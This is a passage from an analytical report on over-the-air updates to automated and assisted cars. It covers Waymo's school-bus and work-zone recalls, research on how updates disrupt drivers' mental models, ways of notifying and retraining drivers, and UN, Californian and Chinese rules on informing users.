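These incidents show a weakness in the 16-event alarm described earlier, which is based on the assumption that events are independent. Seven cars that enter the same roadworks on one day have probably encountered the same cones with the same software. Counting them as seven separate failures exaggerates how often such situations arise, though not how many workers the cars could endanger. Engineers should therefore count the situations as well as the cars. For the same reason, a summer with few incidents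 may mean only that the fleet encountered few confusing closures.

Restriction was still the right first step in both cases because it took effect within a day or so, while the work-zone software took a month from the second restriction. Waymo's mistake was to lift the limits based on evidence that covered too few kinds of closure. Before reopening the freeways, it could have required successful drives with safety drivers through many different work zones, including some with misleading cones or signs.

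### Whether the school-bus repair worked

Violations continued after Waymo installed the repair on every affected car. By 1 December 2025, two weeks later, the Austin school district had counted 20 citations that school year, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* reported another violation on 19 December, in which a car slowed but did not stop while an adult and a child crossed in front of it.

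On 12 January a Waymo in Austin passed a stopped school bus for a different reason, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator. The empty car first stopped correctly and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

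Even if the software update worked exactly as intended, it would not have prevented this violation. The update addressed cars that moved off because they registered themselves as blocking the bus. It did not ensure that a remote worker would see the bus properly and give the right answer. The number of violations therefore measures the performance of the whole service, including its staff, and not just the update.

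In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the reported incidents occurred after the repair, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. This does not by itself mean the rate rose, because the period after the repair is much longer and Waymo's service has expanded. The agency will also look into the causes of the later incidents, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

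Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. At the autumn 2025 pace of 12 citations in seven weeks, it would have received about 24 in 14 weeks of school, so chance is unlikely to explain a total of zero. The claim suggests a real improvement, but it comes from the company and covers only citations, so it would miss any violation that no camera filmed.

Waymo did not restrict its service in this case, although the Austin district had asked it to on 20 November 2025. The district wanted Waymo's cars off its roads while children were getting on and off buses, until the company could guarantee that the cars would obey the law. According to the district, Waymo refused. The company pointed to its general record, which by its own figures includes twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers have. That record is relevant to whether the service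 should exist, but it is a weaker answer to a request that covered a few hours on school days, at a time when the company could not yet be sure that its repair was complete.

### Who decides whether to install it

In a driverless fleet, the operator decides when to impose restrictions, make urgent repairs or issue recalls. At Waymo, an internal Field Safety Committee decides on restrictions and urgent repairs, and an internal Safety Board decides on recalls. Outside authorities intervened after the failures, and California's ban shows that they can then overrule the operator.

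Private owners can often postpone an update, so uptake varies widely. Tesla's 2021 braking correction reached all but 17 cars within days. Volvo had corrected about 91% of the cars in its 2025 brake recall after a month. In its much larger camera recall, it had corrected 33% by mid-July 2025 and 92% by the following January.

There are good reasons to let owners postpone updates. For example, an owner who waited a week to install the October 2025 Jeep update kept a working car. But an owner who refuses a brake repair also endangers other people, who have no say in it. A reasonable rule would require makers to install urgent safety repairs while the car is parked, after notifying the owner, and to leave all other updates optional. This works only if makers send safety repairs separately, because an owner offered a brake correction bundled with a new screen layout has to take both or neither.

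Low uptake also makes the road evidence harder to interpret. Owners who install an update on the first day may drive more, or have newer cars, than those who never install it. If the updated cars then crash less, the software may not be the reason. Engineers can reduce this problem by choosing at random which cars are offered the update first, then comparing all of those cars, including any that did not install it, with the cars not yet offered it.

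### Fast repairs and customers as testers

The best argument for fast updates is that a known fault keeps doing harm until it is fixed. In both the school-bus and work-zone recalls, Waymo updated all its driverless vehicles within two weeks, without any dealer visits. Few mechanical repairs could match that. But the two recalls also show that an update can reach every car without stopping the behavior it was meant to prevent.

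The objection to quick releases is that they turn customers into testers. Elliot Slade told CBS News that he and his fiancée were in a Waymo in May 2026 when it sped up through a freeway construction zone with police in pursuit. He said he thought they were going to die. Nothing in his account suggests that he had agreed to take part in a trial when he ordered the taxi.

Developers can fairly reply that some testing on the public is unavoidable, because nobody can drive hundreds of millions of miles before each release and the rarest faults will appear first among customers. The overall trend may also be good. A data analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, even though its accidents in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as the fleet grew. But the average rate can fall even when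 there is a serious hazard in one kind of place, and the people who work there bear most of the risk.

How fast to release a repair depends on the chance that it makes things worse. Suppose a known fault causes one serious event per million miles in a fleet that drives two million miles a week. Each week of further testing then allows two more events. If the repair has a 10% chance of introducing a fault that is ten times as frequent, sending it to every car at once also causes two events in the first week, on average. On these figures, an immediate release to the whole fleet would not be expected to reduce the number of events that week.

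While a restriction keeps the cars away from the dangerous situation, the old fault does no harm there, and engineers can take the time to test the repair properly. The operator loses fares and passengers get slower journeys, but that seems fair, since the fault would otherwise endanger construction workers and schoolchildren, who get no ride in return.

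## What drivers understand after the car's behaviour changes

Nobody can supervise driver assistance with full attention for hours, so drivers learn where they need to intervene. For example, an owner whose car drifts towards the exit lane wherever the markings divide starts to grip the wheel before each exit and relax in between. She has formed a mental model, a set of beliefs about what the system does, when it fails and what the driver must do.

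An update can make what a driver knows about the car's mistakes out of date. Suppose the old release sometimes drifted out of its lane at exits, and the new one stays in lane there but brakes late for trucks parked partly on the shoulder. The owner still grips the wheel at exits and pays no special attention to parked trucks, because the old release handled them well. A test that scores only the car would record an improvement if the car made fewer mistakes overall, even though the owner now looks for them in the wrong places.

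### How a better release can lead to more uncaught failures

Suppose this owner encounters 100 situations. The old release fails in 10 of them, and she knows all 10. The new release fails in 5, but 3 of those are unfamiliar to her. She catches 90% of the failures she expects and 10% of those she doesn't.

| | Old release | New release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failures she expects | 10 | 2 |
| Failures she does not expect | 0 | 3 |
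| Expected failures she misses | 10 × 0.1 = 1.0 | 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Unexpected failures she misses | 0 | 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 |
| All failures she misses | 1.0 | 2.9 |

The update halves the car's failures from ten to five but nearly triples the number that nobody corrects. Even if only one of the five were unfamiliar, the driver would miss 1.3 failures on average (4 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9), compared with 1 before the update.

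If the driver learns to expect all five failures, she will miss only 0.5 per 100 situations, half as many as under the old release. She misses the same number under both releases once she catches 73% of the three unfamiliar failures. Until she starts to learn, she misses 1.9 more per 100 situations than she did before the update. If she meets 100 situations a week and learns nothing until the end of the fourth week, then everything at once, she misses 7.6 more failures in those four weeks than she would have under the old release. After that she misses 0.5 fewer a week, so she needs another 15 weeks to make up the difference. A maker that changes the car's driving every two months would send the next change before then.

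The result depends on the gap between the two assumed catch rates. A driver who caught 90% of all failures, expected or not, would benefit from the update immediately, but one who caught half of the unexpected failures would still be worse off, with 1.7 misses instead of 1.0.

An update can also lose its benefit without creating unfamiliar failures. If the car drives so smoothly that the owner relaxes and catches 80% of the five remaining failures instead of 90%, she again misses one.

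### Measuring whether an update fits what people have learned

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, studied this problem in any system where software recommends an action and a person accepts or overrides it. One of their examples is a driver supervising a partly automated car, and they mention that similar difficulties had already appeared with Tesla's Autopilot updates.

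They define two kinds of compatible update:

- An update is locally compatible with one person's mental model if the new version acts correctly in every situation where she trusts the system and the old version acted correctly.
- It is globally compatible if the new version acts correctly in every situation where the old one did, regardless of what anyone trusts.

A globally compatible update suits every user, but developers can seldom achieve one in practice. Bansal and colleagues therefore use a score for update compatibility:

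compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right

The score falls as negative flips rise. In the invented example, the old release was right in 90 situations and the new one is right in 87 of those, so the score is 0.967. The owner nonetheless misses nearly three times as many failures, which the score doesn't reflect because it leaves out whether she was watching when the car failed. The local definition includes this, but to use it a developer would have to know what each driver trusts.

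Under Bansal and colleagues' formula, the score is 0 only if the new version fails every case that the old one got right. They write that it is 0 if all the errors are new, but if all five failures in the example were new, the score would still be 85 ÷ 90, or 0.944.

To test the effect on people, the researchers hired workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each worker sorted boxes into defective and not defective in a game with an AI assistant called Marvin. The game assigned the correct answers at random, so workers could learn when Marvin was wrong, for instance on boxes that were both blue and square, but not how to judge the boxes themselves.

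For each box, a worker could accept Marvin's answer, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 cents if it was wrong, or have the correct answer computed and earn nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so always accepting would earn an average of 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per box. Workers could make money only by learning when to trust Marvin.

After 75 of the 150 boxes, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. The workers were in three groups:

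- In one group, Marvin kept making its errors on the same kind of box.
- In the second, the errors shrank to part of the old kind, for example from blue squares to small blue squares. This update was compatible.
- In the third, Marvin began to make errors on boxes it had previously got right.

Compatible updates raised the workers' earnings. With the incompatible update, workers earned less than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to relearn where the updated version failed. Their earnings dropped at the update and then settled at a new level.

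The payments help to explain this. A worker who knows exactly where the old Marvin fails accepts the other 80% of its answers and earns 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 cents per box. Suppose the new Marvin makes new errors on 15% of the boxes, all of them boxes where she trusted the old one, and she keeps accepting its answers there. She now earns 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents per box. If she relearned perfectly, she would earn 3.4 cents. She can gain at most 0.2 cents per box from the better Marvin, but she loses 3 cents per box until she adapts.

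Relearning is probably harder for drivers than for the workers in the game. After the update, workers met an error on about one box in seven and saw the result at once. A driver may go weeks without meeting a failure and may not notice a near miss. Marvin's errors also followed a simple rule based on things the workers could see. Bansal and colleagues found that workers learned more easily when the rule had fewer parts and applied every time. A retrained driving model's failures may be neither simple nor consistent.

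The researchers also measured how compatible models were with their earlier versions after ordinary retraining. They trained models on 200 examples to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and failure to repay loans, then retrained them on 5,000 and averaged the results over 500 runs. All six retrained models were more accurate by the study's measure, but their compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. A score of 0.40 means the new model got wrong 60% of the cases the old one had got right. Few carmakers would release a model trained on only 200 examples, so these scores can't be used to predict those of a vehicle update. But they show that a developer can't assume a more accurate model is compatible with the old one.

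Bansal and colleagues addressed this by penalising new errors during training, much as Yan and colleagues did for image recognition. A strong penalty could again reduce accuracy.

### Drivers who moved to a changed system

The research that deals most directly with drivers and updates comes from the University of Iowa. Kim (2024), in *Driver’s mental model assessment on ADAS after over-the-air updates*, a doctoral dissertation, examined how well people understood changed driver assistance and how confident they were in that understanding. (ADAS stands for advanced driver assistance systems.)

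In the first study, Kim examined the effect of trying the new system. The result depended on the kind of system:

| New system | Understanding among those who tried it | Confidence among those who tried it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collision warning and intervention | No better | Higher |
| Assistance with controlling the car | Better | Not necessarily higher |

One plausible reason is how often each system acts. Lane centring steers continuously, so the driver sees how it handles every bend. A collision warning seldom sounds, and the driver learns little from a drive in which it works correctly about when it would fail to sound. If that is right, drivers cannot easily learn from experience how an update has changed emergency braking. A few good demonstrations could make them trust it more without teaching them its limits.

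In the second study, Kim looked at how knowledge of a familiar system carried over to a new one. Participants understood the new system better where it shared features with the old one, and inconsistent information between the two was associated with difficulty in understanding. This agrees with the result of Bansal and colleagues' game, in a setting much closer to driving. Kim's abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so it supports the mechanism in the invented example but not its numbers.

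For the third study, Kim analysed an owner's manual to identify the tasks that safety depends on, such as monitoring the surroundings, and the errors drivers might make in them. Such an analysis can identify what an update might disrupt before any driver has used the update, but it does not measure how often drivers make the errors.

Kim's second study is closer to the situation after an update than research on people buying their first car with driver assistance, because its participants already had something to unlearn. Owners at home are in a harder position because they may not realise that anything has changed, whereas people in a study know that someone will ask them about the system.

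Iowa researchers have also worked on updates with Toyota's Collaborative Safety Research Center. StatePoint's *Understanding Your Car's Evolving Technology* (2024) reports their finding that drivers are not always sure what new software involves or how to use it. The piece is sponsored content, so it adds little support to the dissertation. According to *Toyota Consumer Education*, a notice about the project, the researchers' next step was to bring participants back for several simulator drives and vary the timing of their instruction.

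### What months of ordinary driving teach

Researchers have studied how people get used to one system more than how they cope when it changes. In *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers’ Mental Models*, Carney, Gaspar and colleagues (2022) followed 37 people who had just bought their first car with adaptive cruise control. The owners answered the same 23 questions six times over about six months. Eight questions were about what the system does and 15 were about its limitations, such as whether it reacts to a traffic cone in the road. The owners also rated their confidence.

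| Average score | At the start | After six months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the system does | 89.5% | 87.8% |
| Its limitations | 57.5% | 65.9% |
| Confidence | 70.6% | 84.1% |

Over six months, the average owner learned about one more of the 15 limitations, but that gain could have been due to chance (p = 0.07). Owners also became more confident, and that increase was much too large to attribute to chance.

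Twelve of the 37 owners ended the study confident but poorly informed. They answered 67% of the questions correctly, but their confidence averaged 90%. During the study, their confidence had risen by 18.5 points and their scores had fallen by 3.6. The fall in scores is weak evidence that their understanding got worse, because Carney and colleagues grouped the owners by their final results, and people selected for low final scores will tend to show a decline. But the grouping does not explain why so many owners were sure of wrong answers after six months of driving.

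Carney and colleagues also describe an earlier road study by Beggiato and others, in which 15 drivers new to adaptive cruise control drove the same route ten times over two months. The drivers learned most on the first drive, and their learning levelled off after the fifth, at about 115 miles. But they seemed less aware of limitations they had not encountered. An update that makes a failure rarer could therefore make drivers forget that it can still happen.

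At the end of the six months, 27 of the owners in Carney and colleagues' study drove in a simulator, where the cruise control failed to respond to several hazards. The researchers compared them with two groups from an earlier experiment, one with extensive training and one with very little. When a vehicle ahead drifted to the side of the lane and the cruise control lost track of it, the owners reacted about as quickly as the trained group. When the cruise control did not respond to a slow motorcycle, they reacted more slowly than the trained group. At a work zone, their reaction times did not clearly differ from those of either group. The simulator's cruise control imitated a 2019 Toyota RAV4's, so it differed somewhat from the systems in many owners' cars.

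Experience can also make drivers less attentive. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, observed 29 people for four weeks as they used Volvo's Pilot Assist, which combines lane centring with adaptive cruise control. In the last two weeks, drivers were more likely to handle a distracting object or take both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist on than when driving manually. Two of the three groups did this more in the second half of the trial than in the first. The third did it often from the start, possibly because they drove mostly where the system worked well. The British evidence review *Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems* also found that drivers paid less attention with Level 2 systems than when driving manually.

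Drivers take some account of the road when deciding whether to use driving assistance. In *Trust but Verify*, a motoring club's summary of research by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, Carey writes that drivers' attention tended to drop after weeks of use, but that they used the assistance more when the highway demanded less of them. This protects them only while they know which roads are easy for the car. If an update makes the car perform worse on a quiet road, the new failure will happen where drivers are most relaxed.

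This research on familiarity supports two parts of the invented example, that drivers ration their attention and that experience leaves gaps in their knowledge. None of it tested what happens when an update changes the system, so it does not show how far drivers adjust after a change.

Experience of an older release may also affect how drivers interpret new information. In *Mind Over Matter*, Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025) had 16 drivers use a car with two modes on a public highway near Gothenburg. One mode was Pilot Assist, and the other appeared to be a Level 3 system but was secretly controlled by a person in the back seat. The researchers explained both modes beforehand, including who was responsible for what, and the participants tried two display designs. With either display, some drivers confused the modes or failed to do what the current mode required. The researchers attributed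 much of this to participants' existing beliefs about automation. Each participant took part in only one drive, with no update. But what an owner learned from an earlier release is also a prior belief, and a clearer display may not be enough to correct it.

Other researchers have found basic misunderstandings among drivers who use or are learning to use this technology. Salehi, Gaspar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Drivers Construct Accurate Understanding of Tesla’s Autopilot?*, report confusion about where drivers cannot use the system and about their role as supervisors. Mohammad, Kim and colleagues, in *Do I have it?*, study how drivers learn which assistance functions their car has. An update that adds or restricts a function makes it harder for drivers to keep track of them.

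### Field reports from cars that receive updates

Tesla owners have more experience of real changes to driver assistance than most drivers, but the research on them is largely descriptive. Mica Endsley, a specialist in how people keep track of what complex systems are doing, recorded her experience of driving a Tesla Model S for six months. In her 2017 paper, she reported problems with training and with forming a mental model, as well as confusion between modes and distraction. A diary can capture small surprises that a questionnaire would miss, but she was one driver with unusual expertise, and most owners would probably notice less.

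Sina Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta. Many described becoming complacent with standard Autopilot as they gained experience, and some admitted to letting their minds wander or driving hands-free. But users found Full Self-Driving Beta stressful and tiring because they had to be ready for unsafe behaviour at any moment.

This suggests that drivers watch more closely when they expect surprises, and that not every update catches them off guard. But beta users had volunteered for unfinished software and knew it would change. An owner with years of trouble-free Autopilot use has less reason to be suspicious after an update. The interviews also relied on people's memories and their willingness to admit misuse.

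Both studies involved cars whose makers changed their software remotely, so they are more relevant than studies of systems that stay the same. But neither tested the same drivers just before and just after a particular release. To measure an update's effect, researchers would need to do that and compare the results with those of drivers whose cars had not yet received the update.

### How many failures it takes to relearn

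Drivers may correct their mental models by driving, as they did when the car was new. The workers in Bansal and colleagues' game adapted, and Beggiato's drivers learned a lot on their first drive. How risky this is depends on how many failures drivers must encounter while they learn.

*Change in Mental Models of ADAS in Relation to Quantity and Quality of Exposure* (Pradhan, Roberts and colleagues, 2023) provides the most useful figures. Sixteen people with little or no experience of adaptive cruise control drove in a simulator four times, about a week apart. On each drive, everyone met the same three common situations that the system could not handle, such as fog or traffic cones at the edge of the lane. Eight people also met two harmless events, while the other eight met two rare situations that the system could not handle, such as a swerving vehicle ahead.

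After each drive, participants rated 54 statements about the system and their confidence in each rating. A confident correct answer earned up to 15 points, the highest possible score, and a confident wrong answer lost up to 30. Over the four sessions, the group that met rare situations averaged 8.1 and the other group averaged 5.8.

The group that met only common situations took four sessions to reach the level the other group reached after one. By then its members had met 12 situations beyond the system's limits, compared with 5 for the other group. Drivers may therefore learn faster from varied failures than from repeated common ones.

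The figures are too uncertain to use as a rule. Each group had eight people, so one or two quick learners could shift the average. Participants first answered the questions after the first drive, so the groups may already have differed before it. Pradhan and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of rare situations from that of meeting more situations per drive.

Better knowledge did not clearly lead to better driving either. The better-informed group switched off cruise control in 16% of the common situations, and the other group in 26%. The researchers found no difference in how well the two groups handled the car afterwards. The better-informed drivers also found the task more mentally demanding.

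A simulator can present five difficult situations in one short drive, but an owner may drive for months before meeting one. If she meets a particular failure once a year on average, she has only a 39% chance of meeting it in the first six months after an update. By then, the maker may have changed the system again.

In the invented example, suppose that a single encounter with a failure teaches her to expect it from then on. She still misses 90% of first encounters, so she misses 2.7 failures on average while learning all three unfamiliar kinds. If she needs five encounters with each kind, she misses 13.5. Every owner has to learn from their own encounters, so 100,000 owners would miss 270,000 failures in the first case and 1.35 million in the second. If one in 10,000 missed failures led to a crash, there would be 27 or 135 crashes, before subtracting those that the update prevents.

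It is acceptable for drivers to relearn a car's behaviour by driving it when the failures are frequent and mild. An owner whose car now slows a little at a bridge on her way to work will learn to expect this within days, at little risk. But driving is a bad way to learn about a rare failure that could kill someone the first time it happens. A developer that has run the old and new releases on the same test cases may already know of such a failure, and can restrict the function or warn owners before they encounter it.

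## Telling drivers and retraining those who teach or supervise them

A warning about a changed car helps only if it reaches the person who will be driving and she then drives differently. In the invented example, the owner's car no longer drifts at exits but now brakes late for trucks parked partly on the shoulder. The maker could prepare her for this in five steps:

1. Decide which changes alter what a driver must do.
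2. Choose whom to tell, and when.
3. Teach the change.
4. Check that the driver has understood it.
5. Withhold the feature from anyone who fails the check, until she passes.

For the first step, engineers can check whether each difference between the releases would put a driver in more danger if she kept driving exactly as she did before the update. The late braking clearly would, unlike a new radio menu. Changes to warnings, controls and permitted operating conditions often would too, as would switching a function off remotely. Tesla did this with emergency braking in October 2021, and many owners found out only from a menu.

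The list of negative flips from testing is a good starting point for a notice to drivers, but some flips don't belong in it. Telling a driver about a failure achieves little if she could not see it coming or could not correct it in time. The maker has to fix that failure or restrict the feature.

The owner needs the information before she agrees to the installation, because she may prefer to wait. Every other driver of the car needs it before using the changed feature for the first time. A car that recognises drivers by their phones or seat profiles can record which drivers have seen it. Other cars can display the question "Have you driven this car since 3 October?"

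### Checking that the driver has understood

A factual quiz may be a poor check of how drivers will use automation. Boelhouwer, van den Beukel and colleagues (2020) left a knowledge test out of *Supporting Drivers of Partially Automated Cars through an Adaptive Digital In-Car Tutor* because they had found earlier that a good score did not predict how people used the automation in a simulator. A better check would be to show drivers short clips of traffic and ask whether they would leave the system on or take over.

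A test with more clips is harder to pass by guessing. If each clip has two possible answers and a driver must get all three clips right, one in eight people who guess will pass. With ten clips and a pass mark of nine, about one in 90 will. Some clips must show situations that the car can handle, or a driver could pass by always choosing to take over.

A maker can reasonably withhold lane centring or adaptive cruise control, because the driver can steer and brake without them, but withholding emergency braking makes no sense, because it protects her whether or not she understands it. A driver who loses lane centring on the morning of a long journey will be tempted to rush the test. The maker could make this less likely by leaving the old software on the car until she has time to take it, unless the update is an urgent repair.

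### Ways to deliver the message

| Method | Who receives it | Main advantage | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release notes | Whoever opens them, usually the owner | Room for every change, and a lasting record | Nobody has to read them |
| Notice on the screen | Whoever is in the driver's seat when it appears | Can appear just before the first use of a changed feature | Room for a sentence or two, and one tap dismisses it |
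| Compulsory tutorial | Every driver, if the car can tell them apart | Can show the situation and test the answer | Delays the journey, so people hurry |
| Lesson during driving | The person driving | Connects a limitation with the road ahead | Takes attention, and a rare situation may not come up |
| Separate consent to a feature | Usually the owner | She can decline the feature and still accept repairs | Agreeing to something does not require understanding it |

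Separate consent would let owners accept a brake correction without also accepting new steering behaviour, but it would give engineers more configurations to test.

A sensible response to the late braking combines a notice before installation, a one-minute tutorial with clips for each driver, and a reminder when the car's map or cameras show a stopped vehicle ahead. The reminder works only when the car detects the vehicle, so the driver must already know about the problem.

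### What training has achieved in experiments

Many drivers learn little from their owner's manual because they don't read it. *What does an Automated Vehicle class as a hazard?* (Merriman, Revell and Plant, 2023) cites a 2002 finding by Mehlenbacher, Wogalter and Laughery that 150 of 365 drivers had not read their manual. The rest had read half of it on average, so the average across all 365 drivers was about 30%.

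Merriman and colleagues then tested an online course with 96 British drivers. Half only read a manual for an imaginary Level 4 car. The other half read the manual and took the course, which used methods from hazard perception training. The two groups were matched on age, gender and how far they felt in control of events. The course group improved more at judging when drivers can switch the automation on. Both groups trusted the automation less afterwards, which is a sensible response to learning its limits.

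The comparison favours the course because its group received extra teaching as well as a different kind, and because the final test was itself in the style of a hazard perception test. Nobody drove, so the experiment shows better judgment on a screen but not what people would do in a car.

Boelhouwer and colleagues did measure driving, in a simulator with 38 students and university employees. The simulated Level 2 car had five functions, including adaptive cruise control and traffic sign detection. Half the participants read a brochure for ten minutes. The others got the same information from a spoken tutor, with pictures on the windscreen, which worked like this:

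- It introduced each function on an empty, straight road.
- As a difficult situation approached, it reminded the driver of the relevant limitation, such as poor camera performance in fog.
- It kept its messages short in complex traffic and saved longer explanations for quiet stretches.
- Afterwards it explained why the driver's decision had been right or wrong.

The tutor never told drivers to take over or said it was safe not to. In the first session, the brochure group left the automation on in 27 of the 95 cases where doing so was unsafe, compared with 13 of 95 for the tutor group. As fog approached, the tutor group took control an average of 11.3 seconds before a possible collision, compared with 3.5 seconds for the brochure group.

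Part of this advantage came from the reminders, because the tutor had just mentioned the relevant limitation. In the next session, without the tutor, the counts were 16 and 12, a difference that could easily be chance. Two weeks later, when 11 people from each group returned, the counts were 6 and 2. By then the tutor group was also switching the automation off unnecessarily more often, in 15 of 44 safe situations compared with 7 of 44 in the other group. Such caution is less dangerous than misplaced trust, but drivers who stop using a helpful feature lose its benefits.

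Doctoral research from Dresden supports teaching during the drive. In a test with 32 people, a tutorial during the first automated drive taught them as efficiently as instruction beforehand and improved their acceptance of the system and how they interacted with it. The test could have missed a real difference, though, because two groups of 16 would give researchers only about an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as one standard deviation, and they would often miss a smaller one. In other experiments from the same project, showing learners their progress raised their motivation (220 people, online), and turning the lesson into a game improved their understanding and how they relied on the system (65 people, in a simulator).

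In all these experiments, people learned a system from scratch. A lesson about an update can be much shorter because it covers only the differences, but it also has to help drivers unlearn a habit that worked before the update. Boelhouwer and colleagues point out that a manufacturer can revise a digital tutor with each over-the-air update, which it cannot do with a printed brochure already in the car.

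### A release note that a driver can use

GM's notes to owners about an update to the 2024 Chevrolet Equinox EV had four short bullet points, one of which reads "Enhancements to diagnostic functionality." GM lists the computer that runs driver assistance among the components in the update. The clearest guidance in the notes is that the radio may stay on for up to five minutes after the driver gets out, and that nobody should service the car during installation.

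If the update did not change how the car drives, adding the sentence "Steering, braking and driver assistance work as before" would have told owners what they most needed to know.

Suppose the maker of the invented car writes in the same style, "Enhancements to lane centring and object response." A usable version would be:

> **If you see a vehicle stopped at the edge of the road, brake or steer around it yourself. Do not wait for the car to react.** Since this update, the car sometimes brakes late for trucks parked partly on the shoulder. It used to brake for them in good time. The car also used to drift sometimes towards the exit where lane markings divide. In our tests, it now stays in its lane, but keep supervising it there. These changes apply to lane centring with adaptive cruise control in release 8.2. Automatic emergency braking has not changed.

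The notice starts with what the driver has to do because many people will read only the first line. It also describes the old behaviour so that she knows which of her habits is out of date. The maker should say that something "has not changed" only if engineers have run tests that support the claim.

A company's lawyers may dislike a plain warning such as "sometimes brakes late". If the maker knows about the fault and finds it too alarming to describe to customers, it should reconsider the release.

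### If nobody reads the notices

Bowden and Chandler found two to seven updates a month for Ford. If each came with a notice, owners would receive 24 to 84 notices a year, and most would soon dismiss them unread.

In the earlier example, missed failures rose from an average of 1.0 to 2.9 per 100 situations. Suppose drivers who absorb the notice catch 90% of the three unfamiliar failures, while the rest still catch 10%. About 79% of drivers would then have to absorb it to bring the average back to 1.0. If 59% did, the same share as had read any of their manual in the 2002 survey, the average would be 1.5.

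Notices that require no action probably make this worse. In *Role of System Status Information in the Development of Trust*, Manser, Campbell and colleagues had 48 people drive simulated Level 3 and Level 4 cars. Half saw a display that flashed yellow and beeped twice when the system met a limitation, such as faded lane markings, but they did not have to respond. In the Level 3 car the message came with visible trouble, such as weaving within the lane, but in the Level 4 car nothing else happened. In their abstract, Manser and colleagues report that people understood the Level 4 system more accurately than the Level 3 one, and mention no benefit from the extra messages.

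The best answer to the objection is to interrupt drivers much less often. If only three changes a year alter what a driver must do, the car can show three notices and put the rest in a log for those who want it. This approach relies on the maker to sort the changes correctly, and a maker under commercial pressure may classify an embarrassing fault as minor. An approval authority could check the sorting by comparing a sample of the notices with the maker's test results.

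For the few changes that could kill someone, the maker should withhold the feature until the driver passes a check, rather than rely on the driver to read a message. This protects people who ignore every message. It also causes some annoyance, which is acceptable three times a year but would not be every fortnight.

### "Able to be informed"

UN Regulation 156, published by UNECE, requires makers to demonstrate that the user is "able to be informed about an update before the update is executed". This is a weaker requirement than people often suppose. The software company itemis, for example, says in its glossary that the user "must be informed" about an update's purpose and impact. Zastrow kept the words "able to be informed" in his summary.

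The difference matters because a page in a menu would probably satisfy the regulation even if no driver opened it. The maker does not have to show that anyone received, read or understood the information.

The regulation is firmer about what the information must contain. Before installation it has to cover:

- the purpose of the update
- any changes to vehicle functions
- how long installation should take
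- which functions may be unavailable during installation
- any instructions that help the user install the update safely

Three of these five items concern the installation. The item on changed functions is broad enough to include the late braking for parked trucks, but the regulation does not require the maker to explain how the driver should respond. After installation, the user must be able to learn whether the update succeeded, what it changed and whether the manual has changed. One message may cover a group of similar updates.

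"Vehicle user" is also a broad term, covering anyone who drives or operates the vehicle, its owner, authorised technicians, and staff or representatives of the fleet manager or the manufacturer. A manufacturer could therefore inform a "user" by telling only the owner, even if her son drives the car the next morning. If two people share a car equally and only one sees the notice, an uninformed driver makes half of the journeys.

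A maker applying for approval must describe, on the application form in the UNECE regulation, how users can learn about an update before and after installation. The authority can then object to a message that few people will find. GlobalAutoRegs lists user notification among the subjects of the proposed revision to the UN's non-mandatory guidance.

### Firmer duties in other rules

UN Regulation 171, on Level 2 driver assistance, comes closer to requiring that drivers understand the system. Messages in the car must actively encourage drivers to understand what the system can do and what remains their job. Makers must also provide free, easily accessible material that explains the system's capabilities and limits in plain language, and the regulation forbids misleading descriptions of those limits. The paragraph on this material does not mention updates, but a video that shows the car braking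 in good time for parked trucks would mislead drivers if the car no longer did so after an update.

The regulation also gives makers good occasions to notify drivers. The system must be off whenever the driver starts the car, and only a deliberate action by the driver may switch it on. A maker could teach the driver about the update at that point. The system must also warn the driver in good time when it detects that it is approaching one of its limits, but for limits it cannot detect, the driver has to rely on what she already knows.

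California's *Vehicle Code section 24011.5*, in force since January 2023, requires anyone who sells a new car with a Level 2 feature, or provides an update that adds one, to give the buyer or owner a "distinct notice". The notice must name the feature and clearly describe its functions and limitations.

This requirement is stronger than "able to be informed", because the maker or dealer has to provide the notice. The section applies only when an update adds a feature, so the late braking would not require a notice, since the car already had lane centring. The notice goes to the buyer or owner, so other drivers in the household and people who later buy the car second-hand have no right to one. The section also does not cover Level 3 features, which the state regulates separately as autonomous vehicles.

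An earlier version of the bill, according to the California Legislature's text, would have prohibited combining the notice with any other notification, but the law as passed omits that sentence. The word "distinct" still suggests that one line among twenty others would not be enough, though the earlier wording would have made this clearer.

China has gone furthest towards compulsory training. Its national standard for Level 2 systems takes effect on 1 January 2027 (AutoTechInsight, *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems*, 2026). The standard sets requirements for the car's displays and controls, instruction manuals and user training (Science and Technology Daily, *National Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems Released*, 2026).

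Under the draft that the industry ministry released for comment in September 2025, the car would have to confirm after each start whether the driver had completed training, according to Yicai Global's *China Opens Draft Safety Standards for L2 Driver Assistance to Public Consultation*. This check would cover each new driver of the car, as long as the car can tell who is in the seat. It would account for updates only if a significant change cancelled the earlier training. Otherwise, a driver who qualified in 2027 would still count as trained after ten updates.

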